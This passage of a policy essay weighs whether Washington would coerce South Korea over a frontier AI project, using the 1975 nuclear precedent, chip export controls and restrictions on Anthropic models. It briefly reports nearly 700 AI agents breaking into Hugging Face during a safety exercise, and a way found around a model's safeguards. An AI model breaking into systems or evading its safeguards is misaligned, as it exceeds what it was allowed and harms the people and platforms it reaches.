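Both lost access to Mythos in June along with everyone else, despite their importance to Nvidia. SK hynix's importance may not have protected SK Telecom, a member of the same business group, from a measure aimed at it alone. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, Wired reported that days before the general ban, the White House had ordered Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access over alleged ties to China. SK Telecom denied having such ties.

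Memory chips are therefore most useful to Seoul as a deterrent against a broad chip embargo, which would invite retaliation and hurt both sides. They are less useful against a narrow step such as withdrawing one AI model, because stopping memory exports in response would cost South Korea far more than losing the model would. Park had no comparable leverage in 1975.

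## Would the United States coerce an ally over frontier AI?

The United States could slow a South Korean frontier project by withholding chips, but it may not want to. In 1975 it pressed Park over his plutonium plans because American officials believed they endangered American interests. No American official is publicly known to have threatened Seoul over its frontier AI project, which the South Korean government announced only in October 2026. Any forecast therefore has to rely on the nuclear precedent and how Washington has treated its allies' AI so far.

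The South Korean case suggests an argument with six premises:

1. The patron sees the ally's capability as a danger.
2. It can detect the effort in time to act.
3. It can withhold something the effort needs.
4. The ally believes the threat.
5. A rule or regime makes the demand legitimate.
6. The patron can offer an acceptable substitute.

If all six premises are true, the patron will probably threaten the ally, and the ally will probably stop. Some premises matter more than others. Washington would have no reason to act if it saw no danger, and nothing to threaten the ally with if it controlled no inputs. Legitimacy and a substitute make coercion easier, but Washington succeeded in 1975 with a weak version of each.

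### Proposals for stopping other countries' AI projects

The best-known proposal for stopping another state's AI project concerns rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that great powers would sabotage any rival that came close to decisive superiority in AI, for fear that the rival would dominate them or that nobody could control its system. They might start with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bomb data centers. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

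They also want to keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. South Korea is neither a rogue actor nor a rival seeking dominance, but if it published the weights of a dangerous model, terrorists could download them. That risk would justify asking Seoul to guard the weights, which is a much smaller demand than asking it not to train the model.

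Research on middle powers, states with some influence but too few resources to lead in AI, mostly considers what those states should do. In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025) argue that such states can neither win a race between superpowers nor stop it alone. One option, which they call the "Vassal's Wager," is to side with a superpower and hope that it wins and still respects its ally's sovereignty. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that middle powers jointly deter everyone, including the superpowers, from building AI far beyond human ability. Under this plan, allies would restrain Washington, as Washington restrained South Korea in 1975.

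None of these works applies its argument to an American campaign against an ally's own frontier AI project, and the studies of allied coercion by Gerzhoy, Lanoszka and Kelly concern nuclear weapons. The six premises are therefore reconstructed from the nuclear record, and none of these writers has defended them as a forecast.

### The danger Washington would see

In 1975 American officials feared that a South Korean bomb would lead neighboring countries to build their own and might draw the United States into a war.

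Since 2025 Washington has worried more that its allies might not buy American AI. On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered the government to promote AI exports, and the Commerce Department launched a program for this in October, according to Smith (2026), in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*. In November 2026, after receiving 78 applications, the department selected 33 groups of companies to offer foreign buyers packages of American hardware, models and applications. The program's stated aims, as The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports, include larger overseas markets and American technological leadership. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, the selected groups also get priority in export reviews. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's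 preferred name for AI.)

Washington also lets governments with large ambitions of their own buy chips. That month it agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). South Korea's planned purchase of about $2.9 billion of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips is small by comparison.

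Commercial rivalry could turn Washington against a South Korean model, since an ally with a good model will buy fewer American ones and may export its own. But the frontier project would earn Nvidia billions, while American model developers would lose some customers in a mid-sized market. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the program for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If the program mostly approves such deals, Washington is not yet using it to discourage allies from building models.

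Fear of dangerous capability is a more serious motive. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, with no exception for allies. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. But Washington was already in a dispute with Anthropic. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist. The order may partly reflect that dispute, so it is imperfect evidence of how Washington would treat an ally.

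American officials might also fear that South Korean developers would lose control of a powerful model. But the best-known accidents so far have been American. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Washington has responded to such incidents mainly with voluntary commitments by companies, so it would struggle to justify threatening an ally over a risk it tolerates at home.

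Most American AI policy reflects concern about China rather than fear of an ally's models. But in 1975 American officials worried about what a South Korean bomb would lead other countries to do, even though they did not expect Park to attack the United States. A South Korean model could create a similar danger if hackers stole it or its developers published it. The first premise therefore holds for a model that could do serious harm if others obtained it, but not for South Korean AI in general.

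### Knowing what a model can do

American diplomats and the CIA discovered Park's program before he had any plutonium.

Washington could discover a South Korean frontier project without spies, because Seoul publishes its AI budgets and the number of chips it plans to buy, and Nvidia knows what it ships. But Washington would also need to know what the model could do, which is much harder to learn in advance.

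In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government wanted a cybersecurity model within the year, made by training its existing national models on security data (Park Chan-kyong, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, 2026). Such training needs far less computing power than building a frontier model from scratch, so it would not require a large chip order that might reveal the project.

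Even a model's developer may discover its dangers late. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release because American officials had learned of a way around its safeguards. Washington could therefore know about a South Korean project for years and learn only days before release that the model was dangerous. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy or publish them within hours, whereas a country with separated plutonium still needs days or weeks to make bomb parts.

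Testing models before release would give American officials more time, and they already do this with some American models. According to Mayer Brown, a second American developer said on 26 June that it had shown the government what its new models could do and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners. Washington could ask Seoul for similar access.

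### Leverage before and after the chips arrive

The United States could withhold reactor credits from Park, but it needed help from France and Canada to cut off his route to plutonium.

The United States would need less help to coerce an ally over AI, because Nvidia's chips and the best substitutes are American. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November 2026, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The new rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* ("US Promotes Overseas Sales of Full-Stack AI/SI Technology"). South Korea is not on that list.

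The rule nevertheless affected a South Korean factory. Samsung now needs an American license to make advanced chips for Chinese companies and has halted some shipments while it waits for one, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recently canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips.

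Washington's leverage would be greatest before the Vera Rubin chips arrive, because an embargo cannot take back installed chips. But at that point nobody would know whether the model they train will be dangerous, and the evidence may come only after the best time to make a threat has passed. Washington did not have this problem in 1975, because the plan for the reprocessing plant was alarming in itself and the reactor credits had not yet been paid out.

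### Why a believable threat might not work

Seoul gave up the French plant only after the American administration itself, and not just Congress, threatened the reactor credits.

Since June 2026, Seoul has had little reason to doubt that Washington could act quickly. Ha Jung-woo, the senior official on South Korea's presidential AI council, warned in August that controls on leading models could return at any time (Nam 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The European Commission cited the ban as a reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against depending on a handful of AI tools.

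American sales to China make an embargo on Seoul seem less likely. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to records disclosed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It is unclear how many the companies received. If most of the approved chips were Nvidia H200s, which are about as fast at training as H100s, they would provide almost ten times the computing power of South Korea's planned 10,000 Vera Rubin chips. Seoul would reasonably ask why Washington would sell to Alibaba, which is on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, but not to an ally. American officials could answer that the November rule tightened their policy toward China, but as far as published accounts show, the rule did not revoke licenses already approved.

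Coercion also requires assuring the target that it will be spared if it complies, and the June order made Washington's assurances less credible. The South Korean organizations lost access to Mythos although they had defied no one. Singapore joined an American-led pact to protect AI technology on 15 November and appeared on the new licensing list the next day. Both measures targeted other countries' hackers or chip smugglers, but they suggest that cooperating with Washington does not guarantee access.

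This can make a more believable threat less effective. Suppose, to use invented figures, that officials in Seoul once saw a 30 percent chance of losing American chips or models if they defied Washington, and a 5 percent chance if they complied. After June they might put those chances at 60 and 40 percent. They would then think defiance twice as likely to lose them access, but complying would lower the risk by only 20 percentage points instead of 25. The higher risk of losing access also makes a domestic model more valuable, since Seoul could keep using it without the American ones.

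President Lee has also committed in parliament to a world-leading South Korean AI model, so abandoning it under American pressure would be the kind of public defeat that Park avoided.

### Legitimacy without a treaty

The NPT gave Washington a promise to hold Seoul to, although it did not forbid the reprocessing plant that Washington wanted stopped.

The treaty also named a clearly forbidden object and had an inspection agency behind it, and AI policy has neither. Two arrangements of September 2026, the White House accord and the US–China dialogue, do much less:

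| | NPT and safeguards | White House accord | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Most of the world's states | Trump and six American companies | Two governments |
| Commitment | Non-nuclear members renounce nuclear weapons | The companies adopt safety controls | The governments exchange views and set up a channel for AI incidents |
| Verification | IAEA inspections | Outside auditors, with no common auditor or method | None announced |
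| Response to a violation | Possible referral to the Security Council | No legal penalty | None announced |
| South Korea's position | Member | Not a signatory | Not a participant |

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to have four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement does not name a common auditor or testing method. An American diplomat could cite the accord as an example for South Korean companies to follow, but could not accuse Seoul of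 violating it.

The US–China dialogue does not cover third countries either. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was due to meet by November. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. The NPT system has had agreed quantities and reporting duties for decades.

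Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their November summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but the summit produced no inspection regime. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed any global regulation that could constrain AI at the Asia-Pacific meeting in Shenzhen that week. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). An American president who rejects global limits on AI would have difficulty claiming to enforce them when making a demand on Seoul.

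South Korea has signed one relevant pact, the San Francisco Declaration, which Singapore also joined. Its signatories promised to protect technologies whose theft or transfer to hostile actors "would confer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage," according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. Washington could cite this promise to ask Seoul to protect a model's weights, but it would be much harder to cite it to argue against training the model.

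The 1975 campaign gives good reason to doubt that legitimacy is essential. American officials pressed Seoul about a lawful plant even though some of them questioned their right to. But the shared aim of limiting nuclear weapons helped bring in Canada and France, and it gave Seoul a respectable reason to back down. Washington needs fewer partners to control AI chips, so it could coerce Seoul without a treaty, but it would have more trouble defending that pressure, especially on a fellow democracy, as Kelly argues about nuclear weapons.

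### What Washington could offer instead

In 1975 Washington offered South Korea help making ordinary reactor fuel and a share in a regional reprocessing plant that did not exist, but neither gave Park a substitute for a bomb.

The United States has more to offer in AI. American companies have the leading models, and the export program can package them with hardware and support. In August 2026 the State Department also started a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). For most South Korean offices and factories, an American model would probably be better than a domestic one.

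But access to American models is a poor substitute if Seoul is building its own because it fears losing that access. Washington would have to limit its own freedom to cut South Korea off. It could promise access for a fixed number of years, or let a copy of a leading model run in a South Korean data center under strict security. Such a promise would resemble the advance consent Washington has given Japan to reprocess spent fuel. The developer would worry about theft of the model's weights, and an American president could still break the promise. Even so, it would reduce Seoul's fear of losing access more than another sales package would.

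### A model some months behind the frontier

Suppose Seoul uses its American chips to train a general-purpose model that is about eight months behind the best American one. Companies elsewhere already offer models with similar abilities. The South Korean government uses the model in public services and defense, and the developers sell it abroad.

Washington would gain little by stopping this project. Attackers could already use comparable models, so an American embargo would not deny them the capability. It would also cost Nvidia sales and anger South Korea, which supplies much of Nvidia's memory. Some foreign customers who distrust American AI might choose a South Korean model over a Chinese one, which would suit American policy.

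A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. If AI keeps improving quickly, a South Korean model trained in 2027 or 2028 could be better at finding software flaws than Mythos 5, which Washington restricted in June 2026. But the Commerce Department lifted those restrictions within weeks, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. This suggests that Washington will accept a very capable model once it is satisfied with the safeguards and with who can use it. By the time South Korea caught up, defenders would also have had several months to repair the flaws that earlier models had found.

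American officials would most likely support this project and also try to sell American models to South Korean customers. They might ask for security checks, but threatening to restrict Nvidia's shipments would make sense only if Washington cared far more about commercial rivalry than it appears to now.

### A dangerous model with open weights

Suppose South Korea develops a frontier model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them with little human help. The developer plans to publish the weights next month. Such a plan is plausible because, by one description, the government aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models.

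Washington's objection would be much stronger if anyone could download the model. North Korean hackers could get it, users with enough skill could remove its safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copies. Loss of control would also be harder to manage, because nobody could supervise every copy.

The United States would probably begin with a limited request, asking Seoul to keep the model's weights closed, protect them from theft and let outside experts test the model. Seoul could agree without losing the capability. It might want the same restrictions itself, since North Korea could use a published model to attack South Korean banks and power stations. Coercion would arise only if Seoul decided that prestige or foreign sales outweighed this danger.

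If Seoul refused, Washington might threaten to stop chip deliveries or to withdraw the licenses for Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China. Such a threat could be believable but come too late, because the damage to factories and data centers would build over months or years, while the developer could publish the weights in an afternoon. Park's reprocessing plant would have taken much longer to build, so American diplomats had months to argue with him. With AI, they would need to reach an understanding with Seoul before the model was finished.

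The demand would also depend on what American and Chinese companies had already released. Stopping the South Korean release would achieve little if one of them had published an equally dangerous model. But if they had all kept such models closed, Seoul would be creating a new danger, and other governments would be more likely to support American pressure.

### Four possible responses

Washington could support Seoul in building its own frontier model. It could encourage dependence by making American AI so attractive that Seoul had less reason to develop a model itself. It could allow the project on conditions, such as inspection and security standards. Or it could use coercion, which means threatening Seoul with a loss unless it changed or stopped the project.

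| Response | Model months behind | Dangerous model with open weights | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Likely | Unlikely while Seoul plans to publish | Prompt approval of chips for the frontier project; joint research or testing |
| Encouraged dependence | Likely, alongside support | Too slow to prevent the release | Discounts or guaranteed access for South Korea if it scales back its own training |
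| Conditions | Possible | Most likely | Chip licenses that require protected weights, outside testing or inspection |
| Coercion | Very unlikely | Possible if Seoul rejects the conditions | A halt to shipments, or a threat over trade or troops, tied to a specific demand about the model |

American support for South Korea's AI project would at first be hard to distinguish from an effort to keep the country dependent, because both involve selling it American technology. The difference would become visible when a South Korean model began to win customers abroad. A U.S. government that supported the project would keep approving sales of new chips, while one that wanted dependence might delay them or offer better terms to countries that bought American models.

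Conditions can become coercive too. If Washington made inspections a condition of supplying the chips, Seoul might have little choice but to accept. But it could still train its model, just as the 2015 nuclear agreement leaves South Korea a route to enrichment with American consent. In 1975, by contrast, the Americans wanted the French plant canceled and rejected even unlimited inspections as an alternative.

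The licensing of the Vera Rubin chips will be an early test. If Washington approves the export without special terms, it probably sees the South Korean project mainly as a sale. If it requires testing and security for model weights, that would suggest it sees a danger it can manage. Only a refusal linked to the frontier project itself would closely resemble the pressure on Park.
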